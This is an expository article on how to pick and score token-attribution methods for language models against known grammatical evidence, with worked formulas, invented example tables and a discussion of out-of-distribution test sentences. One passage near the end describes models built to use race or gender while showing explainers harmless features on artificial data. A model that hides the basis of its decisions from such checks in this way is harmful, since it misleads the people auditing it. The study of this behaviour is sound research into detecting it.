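# Whether out-of-distribution ground truth changes which explanation method to choose for a language model

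## Choosing an explanation method by testing it on known evidence

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. An attribution method takes the model, the input and one of these scores, and gives each input token a number that estimates how much it contributed to the score. Researchers use these numbers to investigate which parts of a text trigger a certain behaviour. Attribution methods often disagree, so the choice of method matters.

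Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, show three explanation methods disagreeing about a single prediction. Their model had read "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" and predicted "are", and each method divided the credit among those seven words differently. Such disagreement also occurs outside language models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) combines interviews with data scientists and a comparison of six methods on four datasets and eight models, and reports frequent disagreement. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cites a median rank correlation below 0.5 from that comparison, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the inputs in the same order.

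Explanation methods can disagree partly because they compute different things. One measures how the output responds to a very small change in a token, while another measures what happens when the token is removed, and the two may rank the tokens differently. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and that which of two explanations is correct usually depends on which assumptions one prefers.

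That is little help to a researcher with one model and one question. Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, describes a common practical solution. The researcher runs the candidate methods on sentences where it is already known which words a correct prediction depends on, and picks the method that is best at finding those words.

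### Three ways of scoring a token

Suppose a model reads "The niece of the senators" and continues with "has". The word to be explained, "has", is the target, and the tokens before it are the prefix. The model represents each token as a vector, called its embedding. Here $x$ is the sequence of embeddings, $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $q(y_t \mid x)$ is the model's output for the target $y_t$, such as its logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability). *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) describes three explanation methods in this notation.

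Gradient norm takes the gradient of the output with respect to a token's embedding and measures its size:

$$g(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\, q(y_t \mid x), \qquad S_{GN}(x_i) = \lVert g(x_i) \rVert_{1}$$

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the output changes with one dimension of the embedding. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of these entries, so the score is never negative. It measures how sensitive the output is to "niece", but not whether "niece" pushed the output up or down.

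Gradient × input takes the dot product of the same gradient with the embedding itself:

$$S_{GI}(x_i) = g(x_i) \cdot x_i$$

This score has a sign. It is a straight-line estimate of how much the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero.

Input erasure carries out that change instead of estimating it. With $x_{\neg i}$ for the input in which the embedding of token $i$ is zero, the score is

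$$S_E(x_i) = q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})$$

Erasure requires running the model again for every token, so it takes more compute than the gradient methods on long texts. Partly for this reason, Serrano compares only gradient norm and gradient × input.

Gradient norm and gradient × input both use the gradient, but they can rank words differently. For example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions, "niece" has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 1), and "senators" has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.2). The L1 gradient norm is 1.5 for "niece" and 0.5 for "senators", so "niece" ranks higher. Gradient × input is 1 − 1 = 0 for "niece" and 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for "senators", so "senators" ranks higher.

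All three methods are old for the field but remain in use. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses all of them, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares gradient × input with occlusion, a method closely related to erasure that masks or replaces tokens. Methods with the same name can differ between papers, so a finding about gradient × input in one paper may not hold in another. The 2025 paper, for example, takes the L2 norm of the product of gradient and embedding, which discards the sign.

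All three methods are open to objection. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticizes gradients because the model's sensitivity to a tiny change in the input may not match the effect of a change as large as a person would make. It criticizes erasure because an input with a part removed is unlike anything the model saw in training. Erasure therefore produces an out-of-distribution input even when the original sentence is ordinary.

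### Why "has" and not "have"

A plain attribution for "has" combines the reasons the model chose a verb, the present tense, this particular verb and the singular. Yin and Neubig give the example of the prefix "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Plain methods such as gradient × input usually give the most credit to the token just before the target, here "from". "From" does call for a form in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit. To see why the model chose "barking" over "crying", one has to look at "dog".

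A contrastive explanation therefore names an alternative, the foil, and asks why the model scored the target above it. With "has" as the target $y_t$ and "have" as the foil $y_f$, the formulas become

$$g^{*}(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\bigl(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\bigr)$$

$$S^{*}_{GN}(x_i) = \lVert g^{*}(x_i) \rVert_{1}, \qquad S^{*}_{GI}(x_i) = g^{*}(x_i) \cdot x_i$$

$$S^{*}_{E}(x_i) = \bigl(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\bigr) - \bigl(q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\bigr)$$

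Erasure shows the effect most plainly. The outputs below are invented.

| Input | Output for "has" | Output for "have" |
|---|---|---|
| Full prefix | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| "niece" erased | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| "senators" erased | 3.0 | 0.8 |

Plain erasure gives "senators" 2.0 and "niece" 1.5, because erasing the last noun makes any verb less likely. Contrastive erasure cancels any effect a token has equally on both verb forms, so it gives "niece" 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5 and "senators" 2.0 − 2.2 = −0.2.

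For erasure and gradient × input, the contrastive score is the plain score for the target minus the plain score for the foil. For gradient norm, one has to subtract the foil's gradient from the target's before taking the norm, because subtracting the two norms generally gives a different result.

Ding and Koehn isolate the grammatical choice differently. They replace the model's last layer with a new one, trained to predict only "singular" or "plural", and explain that prediction. This also filters out the choice of verb, but the model they explain is slightly altered.

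### Where the known evidence comes from

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, give two reasons not to rely on human annotators to mark the words that matter. Annotation is expensive, and it records what people attend to, which may differ from what the model uses. For example, in a collection of newsgroup posts they used, the family name "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier probably learns to associate the name with electronics, and one of their explanation methods marked it as relevant, but the human annotator did not.

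Grammar can provide ground truth without annotators. In English, the subject determines whether a present-tense verb is singular or plural, regardless of the words between them. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with "the girl thinks", "the girl you met thinks" and "the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks". In the last example, the verb is still singular even though a plural noun comes right before it. The word "girl" is therefore an evidence token, and the ground truth for a sentence marks all such tokens. Serrano explains the logic with a thought experiment in which every evidence token in the prefix is masked, leaving nothing to decide between singular and plural. A model that gets the verb right must therefore have used at least some of the evidence, and a good attribution method should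 rank that evidence high.

How much a test on known evidence proves depends on the difference between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did to reach its output, and plausible if it matches what people expect.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that any evaluation based on human-provided correct answers tends to measure plausibility, because such answers reflect what a model ought to do. Ding and Koehn accept this and call their own agreement test a test of plausibility. They partly address the objection by also scoring cases where the model picks the wrong verb form. In those cases, a method passes only if it gives the most weight to a noun that matches the wrong verb form in number, since that noun presumably misled the model.

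Serrano's thought experiment supports a stronger reading, but only for a model that consistently gets agreement right. On a single sentence, the model chooses between two verb forms, so it would often choose correctly by chance even if it ignored the subject. The test therefore bears on faithfulness to the extent that the model follows the agreement rule, which is a safer assumption for English agreement than for most things we might want to explain.

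### BLiMP and its odd sentences

Several of these tests take their sentences from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built to test language models on English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, covering 12 grammatical phenomena. The two sentences in a pair differ in one point, and only one is acceptable, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A script generates the pairs by inserting words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items into templates written by linguists. Six of the sets test subject-verb agreement, and some of those include a distractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number.

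Scripts of this kind produce sentences that nobody would write. Serrano quotes "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes" and "These teenagers who aren't revealing Tina are concurring", and calls the artificial meaning an intended characteristic of BLiMP. Warstadt and colleagues, however, annotated their vocabulary so that the sentences would make sense, and they list implausible ones, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", as an occasional limitation. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) finds that implausible meanings are common. The designers clearly wanted to control every difference between two sentences, and the oddness looks more like a side effect of that control than a goal.

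Other researchers have deliberately created nonsense sentences. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could predict "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not, without any grasp of the sentence's structure. To prevent this, Gulordava and colleagues replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form, producing strings like "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) gives a matching pair, in which "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park" becomes "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy". Without meaning or familiar phrases, the main clue left is the grammatical subject. Nonsense also makes ground truth easier to establish because a model is unlikely to have memorised it. Serrano points out that in a sentence memorised from the training data, any token of the prefix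 might be part of the reason for the next one.

Warstadt and colleagues defend their implausible sentences by arguing that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so a difference in probability still comes from the grammar. This argument works for comparing two sentences but not for attribution. Subtracting the foil's gradient removes what "has" and "have" share, but both gradients are still computed on the same implausible prefix.

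Text is out of distribution for a model when it is unlike what the model was trained on or usually produces. Researchers commonly gauge this by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. If a model processes a sentence about a niece on her slopes in an unusual way, the method that best traces the processing there may be a poor choice for a news report. But the difference between the texts may equally not matter, because the agreement rule is the same in both, and a model that has learned the rule could use the same internal computation to apply it whatever the words mean.

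### What changes between the test and the use

Suppose a paper finds gradient norm best for GPT-2 on BLiMP, and a reader wants to use it on a newer model that answers questions about novels. The oddness of the test sentences is only one of the things that could spoil the advice. There are three separate questions here:

- Is the text unusual? To find out whether this matters, keep the model and the grammatical rule, and replace odd sentences with ordinary ones.
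- Is the model a different one? Here the sentences stay the same and another model reads them.
- Is the evidence of a different kind? A subject settles the number of a verb. A book's title settles the name of its protagonist, which is a matter of knowledge and not of grammar, and a method that finds the one sort of evidence may miss the other.

If the best-performing method changes, any of the three may be the cause, so an experiment has to hold two constant to isolate the third. This is difficult with either kind of test set. A model-agnostic set uses the same annotated sentences for every model, which allows a clean comparison between models, but those sentences may be further out of distribution for one model than for another. A model-specific set, such as one the model wrote itself, can avoid out-of-distribution text, but comparing two models then also means comparing two sets of sentences.

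The result includes both a ranking and a recommendation, and either can change without the other. The ranking is the order of the methods by score. The recommendation is the method to use, or "none" if no method clearly beats the random baseline, which is the score for a random ordering of the prefix tokens. If two methods swap places but both still score below the baseline, the ranking changes and the recommendation stays "none". If gradient norm was the only method worth using and its score falls to the baseline, the recommendation becomes "none" even if gradient norm still ranks ahead of gradient × input. How clearly a method must beat the baseline is a matter of judgement, and when a method scores close to the baseline, a small change in its score can change the recommendation.

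## Marking the evidence and scoring the methods

In a test on known evidence, the researcher chooses a target and a foil for each sentence, marks the evidence tokens in the prefix, ranks the prefix tokens by each method's scores, and counts how far down each ranking the first evidence token comes. The researcher's choices in either the marking or the counting can change which method looks best.

### Choosing the target and marking the evidence

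The evidence has to be marked token by token. Mistral 7B, one of the three models Serrano tested, splits her example "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes" into "A", "nie", "ce", "of", "most", "sen", "ators", "hasn" and further tokens. The target is "hasn", the prefix is the seven tokens before it, and the foil is the matching piece of "haven't".

Researchers can mark evidence by rule or by hand. Yin and Neubig wrote a rule for each of five grammatical phenomena in BLiMP. For subject-verb agreement, spaCy, a program that analyses grammar, finds the subject of the target verb, and the rule marks it as evidence. In "Craig explored that grocery store", where the foil is "stores", another rule marks "that". Such rules can process thousands of sentences with little effort, but Yin and Neubig warn that their rules, which they designed for BLiMP, may not work on other text.

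Serrano also used spaCy for BLiMP, but she marked the model-written sentences by hand. Besides the subject, she marked earlier verbs that reveal its number, such as "were" in "The students who were playing basketball during lunch have been suspended", and quantifiers that require a plural noun, such as "Several". She left out "some of", because both "some of the cake is" and "some of the cakes are" are correct. She did all the marking herself, so there is no second annotator's version to compare it with.

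### Ranking the tokens and counting

The next step is to sort the prefix tokens from highest to lowest attribution score. The table below gives invented scores for two methods on the niece sentence, with "nie" and "ce" as the evidence. The unsigned method stands in for gradient norm, and the signed method for gradient × input.

| Token | Evidence | Unsigned method (invented) | Signed method (invented) |
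|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| nie | yes | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| ce | yes | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| of | | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| most | | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| sen | | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| ators | | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The first evidence token in both rankings is "ce". The unsigned method ranks it second, behind "ators", and the signed method ranks it fifth, behind "ators", "sen", "A" and "most".

Three measures use this rank, $r$, and each averages a different quantity over sentences. Probes needed averages $r$ itself, the fraction of the prefix checked averages $r/n$, where $n$ is the number of prefix tokens, and mean reciprocal rank averages $1/r$. Lower is better for the first two measures, and higher is better for mean reciprocal rank. On the example sentence, the unsigned method scores 2 probes, a fraction of 0.29 and a reciprocal rank of 0.5, while the signed method scores 5, 0.71 and 0.2.

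Serrano reports the fraction because a longer prefix does not necessarily contain more evidence, so plain counts are hard to compare between short and long sentences. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use only mean reciprocal rank and call the probes-needed measure redundant alongside it. The two measures usually agree, but they can favor different methods. For example, if one method ranks the evidence first in one sentence and sixth in another, and a second method ranks it third in both, the second needs fewer probes on average (3 against 3.5), but the first has the higher mean reciprocal rank (0.58 against 0.33). This happens because reciprocal rank drops sharply after first place but barely changes between fifth and sixth.

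Yin and Neubig also use the dot product, which ignores the ranking and adds up the attribution scores of the evidence tokens. Ferrando and colleagues reject this measure because it favours gradient norm, whose scores are never negative. A method that gave every token in the niece sentence a score of 1 would have a dot product of 2 without distinguishing any token from any other. A signed method that gave "ce" 0.5, "nie" 0.1 and every other token a negative score would rank the evidence perfectly but have a dot product of only 0.6.

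Ranking removes this advantage but still treats the two kinds of method differently. Serrano sorts by signed value, so gradient × input puts a token at the bottom if that token appears to push strongly towards the foil. Gradient norm, which ignores direction, would rank the same token near the top.

### What a random order would score

A rank of 2 means little until we know what rank a random ordering would give on average. Yin and Neubig estimate this average by giving each token a random score between 0 and 1, but it can also be derived exactly.

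Suppose a prefix has $n$ tokens, of which $k$ are evidence. In a random ordering, the $k$ evidence tokens leave $k+1$ gaps: one before the first evidence token, one after the last, and $k-1$ in between. Each of the $n-k$ other tokens is equally likely to fall into any of these gaps. On average, therefore, $(n-k)/(k+1)$ of them come before the first evidence token. Adding 1 for the evidence token itself gives its expected rank:

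$$E[r] = 1 + \frac{n-k}{k+1} = \frac{n+1}{k+1}$$

With seven prefix tokens and two evidence tokens, the baseline is 8/3, or 2.67 tokens (0.38 of the prefix). The unsigned method needed 2 tokens, or 0.75 times the baseline, which is better than chance. The signed method needed 5, or 1.88 times the baseline.

Mean reciprocal rank needs its own baseline, because the average of $1/r$ is not 1 divided by the average of $r$. In a random ordering of this prefix, the first evidence token has rank 1 with probability 6/21, rank 2 with probability 5/21, and so on down to rank 6 with probability 1/21, so the average of $1/r$ is 0.53. The unsigned method's reciprocal rank was 0.5, slightly worse than chance, although the method beat chance on probes needed. One sentence is not enough to judge a method, but this example shows that whether a method near the baseline beats chance can depend on the measure.

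The baseline also varies widely between test sets. For Mistral, Serrano reports that a random ordering checks 0.53 of the prefix on BLiMP, 0.45 on agreement sentences that Mistral wrote, and 0.15 on sentences that name a book and its protagonist. In the book sentences, every token of the title counts as evidence, so a random ordering soon reaches one. A score of 0.40 would be better than chance on both agreement sets but far worse than chance on the book sentences. Scores from different test sets are therefore comparable only after dividing each by its own set's baseline.

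The same caution applies when comparing two models on the same sentences, because models split words into tokens differently. On BLiMP, a random ordering needs 3.85 tokens for Llama 2 and 3.39 for OLMo, the other two models in Serrano's study.

After the division, a score of 1 means chance on every test set, but the best possible score still varies between sets. A perfect method needs one token, so its ratio is $(k+1)/(n+1)$, which is 0.38 for the niece prefix and 0.27 for a prefix of 25 tokens with six evidence tokens. The ratio reliably shows whether a method beats chance, but a method that scores 0.6 on one set and 0.5 on another does not necessarily work better on the second.

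### Whether the model used the marked evidence

The procedure depends on Serrano's premise that a model which gets the target right has used some of the evidence. The test can go wrong here in several ways besides lucky guesses.

The model may choose the wrong word. Ferrando and colleagues measured how much the evidence tokens raised the score of the correct word over the incorrect one in GPT-2 XL. They used their own attribution method, ALTI-Logit, which adds up each input token's contributions across layers. When the evidence contributed little, the model was considerably more likely to choose the wrong word. This finding depends on ALTI-Logit being accurate, but it is what one would expect. In such sentences, a faithful method should rank the evidence low, and the test would count that against the method.

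This effect can change which method scores best. Suppose a model picks the wrong verb in one sentence out of ten, and all the prefixes resemble the niece prefix. A perfectly faithful method might rank the evidence first when the model is right and put both evidence tokens last, at ranks 6 and 7, when it is wrong. It would need 1.5 probes on average. A method that always ranked the subject first, whatever the model did, would score better because it would need only 1.

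Serrano does not describe any step that removes wrongly answered sentences from the BLiMP test. This is less of a problem for the model-written sentences, because the model itself produced the correct verb. A simple precaution would be to keep only the sentences where the model scores the target above the foil. Another would be to follow Ding and Koehn, who expect the evidence in wrongly answered sentences to be a noun of the wrong number.

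A sentence may also contain more than one sufficient cue. In "Many people have hidden away", either "Many" or "people" is enough to show that the verb must be plural. If the annotation marks only the noun and the model relies on the quantifier, a faithful method loses points for correctly identifying the quantifier. Ferrando and colleagues therefore dropped two BLiMP sets on subject-verb agreement in which a large share of the sentences had a quantifier followed by a noun and a verb.

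That does not fully solve the problem. They kept a set with distractors, which contains sentences such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where "A" already shows that the subject is singular. Serrano's "These teenagers who aren't revealing Tina are concurring" has three cues, in "These", "teenagers" and "aren't".

One response is to mark every cue and require a method to find only one of them. This avoids penalising a faithful method for omitting a cue that the model ignored. But it makes the test easier, since a random ordering reaches a marked cue sooner, and it cannot show whether the method found the cue that the model used. A cleaner solution is to remove the extra cue from the sentence. Replacing "A" with "The" in the niece sentence leaves the subject noun as the only word that determines the verb's number.

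Sometimes the annotator misses a cue. The worked example above treated "nie" and "ce" as the only evidence, but "A" also indicates the singular. Marking "A" as a third evidence token lowers the random baseline from 2.67 tokens to 2. The unsigned method still finds its first evidence token at rank 2, which is now no better than chance. The signed method improves to rank 3, which is still worse than chance. Marking one more token therefore changes the recommendation for this sentence from the unsigned method to neither method.

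Most of the BLiMP prefixes in Serrano's test probably had only one marked token, judging by her random scores. By the formula, with a random ordering of a seven-token prefix, an average of 0.57 of the prefix must be checked to reach an evidence token if one is marked, and 0.38 if two are. The reported score for Mistral is 0.53, much closer to the first figure. Determiners and earlier verbs were therefore probably seldom marked along with the subject. Her hand marking of the model-written sentences did include some of those cues, so the two test sets may differ in annotation as well as in how natural their sentences are.

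Researchers can build sentences so that there are fewer cues to miss. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences about people from Wikipedia summaries of novels and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each. A classifier must tell the versions apart. Since the versions differ only in words such as "she", "he" and "they", those words are the ground truth.

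Wilming and colleagues accept that a model might use only some of the marked words. They therefore score a method by the share of its attribution that falls on marked words, after rescaling the attributions to be non-negative and add up to 1. If two words are marked and a method gives 0.9 to one and nothing to the other, it still scores 0.9. The rescaling also prevents a method from scoring higher just by producing larger numbers, which is possible with the plain dot product.

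Even this ground truth describes the data, not the model. A classifier that learned stereotypes during its earlier training might use "kitchen" as a clue to gender, although the word appears in all three versions. Wilming and colleagues compared versions of BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large body of text, with a one-layer model trained only on their sentences. Almost all attribution methods scored higher on the one-layer model. They attribute this to its lack of bias from pre-training, although it may also be easier to explain. Because the same methods and marked words produced different scores for different models, a low score does not by itself show that the method is at fault.

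### Training a model so that its rule is known

A more direct way to find out what a model uses is to train it on a task it can solve perfectly only by following a known rule. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) did this with artificial grammars in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. They tested methods that score pairs of tokens instead of single tokens, so their results don't directly evaluate gradient norm or gradient × input, but the same design could be used to test those methods too.

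Their first language consists of strings whose first two symbols are identical, such as "aabcb". A small neural network learned to distinguish these from strings in which one of the first two symbols had been changed, such as "cabcb". To reach 100% accuracy on the training and test strings, as it did, the network had to compare the first two symbols, since the rest of the string doesn't help tell them apart. A good method should therefore give that pair the highest score.

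The methods remove symbols from the string and measure how the output changes, so something must replace the removed symbols. The table shows how strongly the results depended on the replacement. A score of 1 means the method always ranked the correct pair highest, and a random ranking would score about 0.5. Group ablation removes both symbols of a pair at once. Archipelago keeps the symbols in question and removes the others. The Shapley interaction index averages the effect of a pair over all combinations of the remaining symbols.

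| Method | Zeros as replacement | Symbols from valid strings | Symbols from corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Known evidence revealed that two methods could be perfect or no better than chance, depending on a technical setting. A researcher could not have discovered this from the explanations alone.

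The second language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, and the explanation method should link each bracket to its partner. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that perfect accuracy again proves that the network follows the grammar. But a network that only counted brackets would also have been 100% accurate, because they made each incorrect string by changing one bracket, which always leaves at least one type with unequal numbers of openings and closings. The results suggest that their network did more than count, since two methods always identified the correct partner when they replaced removed brackets with the other type. A counting network would have treated several closing brackets as interchangeable.

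They then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. A method scored well if it linked each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The best settings differed from those for brackets. On brackets, group ablation scored 0.68 with zeros as replacements and 0.94 with replacements drawn from the training strings. On English, it scored 0.70 with zeros and 0.49 with replacements drawn from a large collection of books.

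Jumelet and Zuidema offer two possible explanations. The results from artificial languages may not carry over to natural language, or RoBERTa may rely less on grammatical dependencies than they assumed. They cannot tell which is true, because they do not know what rule the model follows in English. They call this the Attribution Generalisation problem. An artificial grammar makes the ground truth much more certain, but only for a tiny network that nobody needs to explain.

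### Judging explanations without ground truth

Some researchers conclude that evaluation should not use ground truth. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that a fixed correct answer for each input ignores which model is being explained. If two models recognise the same object in a picture from different pixels, their explanations should differ, but a test that rewards highlighting the object counts the same explanation as correct for both. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, develop the objection for Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make nearly the same predictions by different means. They argue that the purpose of an explanation is to reveal such differences, and that a fixed answer rewards methods that hide them.

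They also object to the most common alternative, which is to change the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the output changes, because the altered inputs, as with erasure, may be unlike any real data. The same objection would apply to BLiMP if its sentences are out of distribution for the model.

Their own proposal, AXE, judges an explanation by whether the features it identifies can predict the model's output. Suppose a model predicts diabetes from a table of patient data, and an explanation for one patient ranks glucose and age highest. AXE finds the patients in the dataset most similar to this one in glucose and age, ignoring everything else. It then uses the model's outputs for those neighbours to predict the model's output for this patient. AXE repeats this for every patient, and the explanations score well if the predictions are usually correct. It doesn't create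 artificial patients or require marked evidence.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to fool two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. The models used race or gender to make decisions about real people but behaved differently on artificial data, so that LIME and SHAP would report harmless features instead. In all ten cases, AXE scored explanations naming the protected feature higher than those naming the harmless ones. A measure based on changing the important features failed in three cases, and one based on changing the unimportant features failed in seven.

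This is good evidence that AXE can detect a kind of deception that the other measures miss. But Rawal and colleagues could tell which explanations were correct only because they knew that the models used race or gender. Some kind of ground truth seems hard to avoid when testing whether a method, or a way of scoring methods, works at all.

A defender of annotated sentences can also point out that AXE applies to tables, where every row has the same columns. In text, the second token is "nie" in one sentence and something unrelated in the next, so anyone applying AXE to text would first have to decide what makes two sentences similar "on the subject".

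Even with that solved, a more basic problem would remain, because a feature can predict the output without the model using it. BLiMP's distractor sentences are an extreme case. The distractor always differs from the subject in number, so a plural distractor predicts a singular verb as reliably as a singular subject does. If the model follows the agreement rule, an AXE score based on these sentences would be perfect both for an explanation that named "senators", the distractor, and for one that named "niece", the subject, whereas the grammatical annotation would distinguish them.

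The objection about different models is harder to answer. It is weakest when only the marked tokens could determine the correct verb, since every model that reliably gets the verb right must then use them. It still applies when a sentence contains several cues. One model may rely on "A" and another on "niece", and an annotation that accepts both will give a full score to a method that highlights the cue the model didn't use.

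## Telling whether test text is out of distribution, and producing text that is not

To find out whether out-of-distribution sentences distort a test of attribution methods, a researcher needs a way to measure how far out of distribution a sentence is, as well as in-distribution sentences with known evidence. Serrano used perplexity as the measure and had the models write the in-distribution sentences.

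### Measuring surprise

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, whose fourth root is 0.1, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 10. The perplexity would be the same if each token had been one of ten equally likely options.

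The table gives the average perplexities that Serrano measured on BLiMP's distractor sentences and on the agreement sentences that each model wrote.

| Model | BLiMP | Model's own sentences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 176 | 26 | 6.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 946 | 43 | 22 |
| OLMo 7B | 515 | 43 | 12 |

Serrano concludes that BLiMP is out of distribution for all three models. For comparison, she notes that by 2018 a weaker model had a perplexity below 20 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This comparison makes BLiMP look more unusual than it is, because a model has no earlier words to go on at the start of an isolated sentence but many in the middle of an article. If the first token has a probability of 1/1,000 and every later token 1/20, a 15-token sentence has a perplexity of 26, while a 500-token article has a perplexity just over 20.

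The comparison within each row is fairer, because Serrano also scored the model-written sentences in isolation. The prefixes of these sentences are a few tokens longer than BLiMP's, but this can explain very little of the gap, since under the same assumptions, lengthening a sentence from 15 to 20 tokens lowers its perplexity only from 26 to 24.

### What the averages hide

One rare word can greatly raise perplexity. If the last token in the four-token example is an unusual name with a probability of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the perplexity rises from 10 to 100, although the grammar is the same. The effect is smaller in a longer sentence because the average includes more tokens.

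A few extreme sentences can likewise dominate the average for a whole set. Suppose nine sentences have a perplexity of 50 and a tenth has 9,000. The mean is 945, almost the same as Mistral's 946 for BLiMP. Averaging the log-probabilities before taking the exponential gives only 84, if the sentences are equally long. Serrano does not say which kind of average she used, so the 946 could come from a set that is odd throughout or one with a few very odd sentences.

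Comparing different rows of the table is riskier still, because models split words differently. A word with a probability of 1/10,000 has a perplexity of 10,000 if it is a single token. If another model splits it into two tokens with probabilities of 1/10,000 and 1, the perplexity is 100, although both models give the word the same probability. Mistral, unlike the other two models, is also instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests), so it may give a lower probability to a bare sentence with no request. This cannot fully explain its high score on BLiMP, because its own sentences were just as bare and scored 43.

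Another problem is that these perplexities cover whole sentences, while a left-to-right model predicts "hasn't" before it processes "descended most slopes". Those later words raise the sentence's perplexity without affecting the attribution for the verb, so the perplexity of the prefix would be a better guide.

### Odd words, odd structure and damaged text

Perplexity rises when a sentence has unusual words, meaning or structure, but these cause different problems for an agreement test. "The niece of the senators has melted" has a strange meaning but an ordinary structure, so a model could find its subject in the usual way. The same model could still have trouble with "The cat the dogs the boy owns chase is grey", which puts ordinary words in a rare structure.

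*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) makes a related distinction between features that help a classifier choose a label and background features. In a film review, words such as "best" help to decide whether the review is positive, while its being about a film rather than a book is background. The paper compares two ways of detecting unfamiliar text, perplexity and low classifier confidence, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the background changed from film reviews to reviews of businesses, perplexity scored 98.7 and confidence 57.5. When the text came from news categories the classifier had never seen, perplexity scored 60.2 and confidence 78.9.

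In an agreement test, the evidence tokens are the words that decide the answer, and the rest of the content, such as whether nieces descend slopes, is background. The oddness in BLiMP is of this background kind, so perplexity should be good at detecting it. But a change of background need not lower accuracy on the task. The classifier trained on film reviews was 93.8% accurate on film reviews and 94.4% accurate on the business reviews. By contrast, the accuracy of a classifier that judged whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 77.9% on text from different genres. High perplexity is therefore a reason to check whether a model's behaviour has changed, but it does not show that it has.

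Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a text is ordinary either. Arora and colleagues found that language models give repetitive text high probability, and that perplexity mostly failed to detect datasets designed to expose classifiers' weaknesses.

Deleting tokens can also put text out of distribution. BLiMP's sentences are odd but complete, whereas tests that delete tokens leave fragments such as "A of most senators".

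How unusual a damaged text is depends on the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, counted a text as out of distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. After they masked important tokens, at least 93% of the texts were out of distribution for an instruction-tuned version of the model Gemma, but at most 0.5% were for a version fine-tuned on the same dataset.

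Serrano supports her concern about BLiMP partly with research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and on inputs altered to manipulate explanations. This research is weak evidence about BLiMP because people design such inputs to change what a model or an explanation does, and nobody designed the niece sentence for that purpose.

### Agreement in sentences without meaning

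Studies of nonsense sentences are more relevant. If a model applies the agreement rule regardless of what the words mean, it should be about as accurate on nonsense as on meaningful sentences. Gulordava and colleagues tested this with LSTMs, an older type of neural network. In English, accuracy was 81.0% on sentences from an annotated corpus and 74.1% on nonsense versions with the same structure. The drop was similar in Italian and Russian and about twice as large in Hebrew.

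The English average combines two opposite results from only 41 original sentences. Accuracy fell from 89.6% on the original sentences to 68.7% on nonsense ones when a clause separated the subject from the verb, but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% when the test involved two verbs joined by a conjunction. Gulordava and colleagues suspect that some of the original sentences were ambiguous. One contained "if you have any questions or need", where "needs" would also have been possible.

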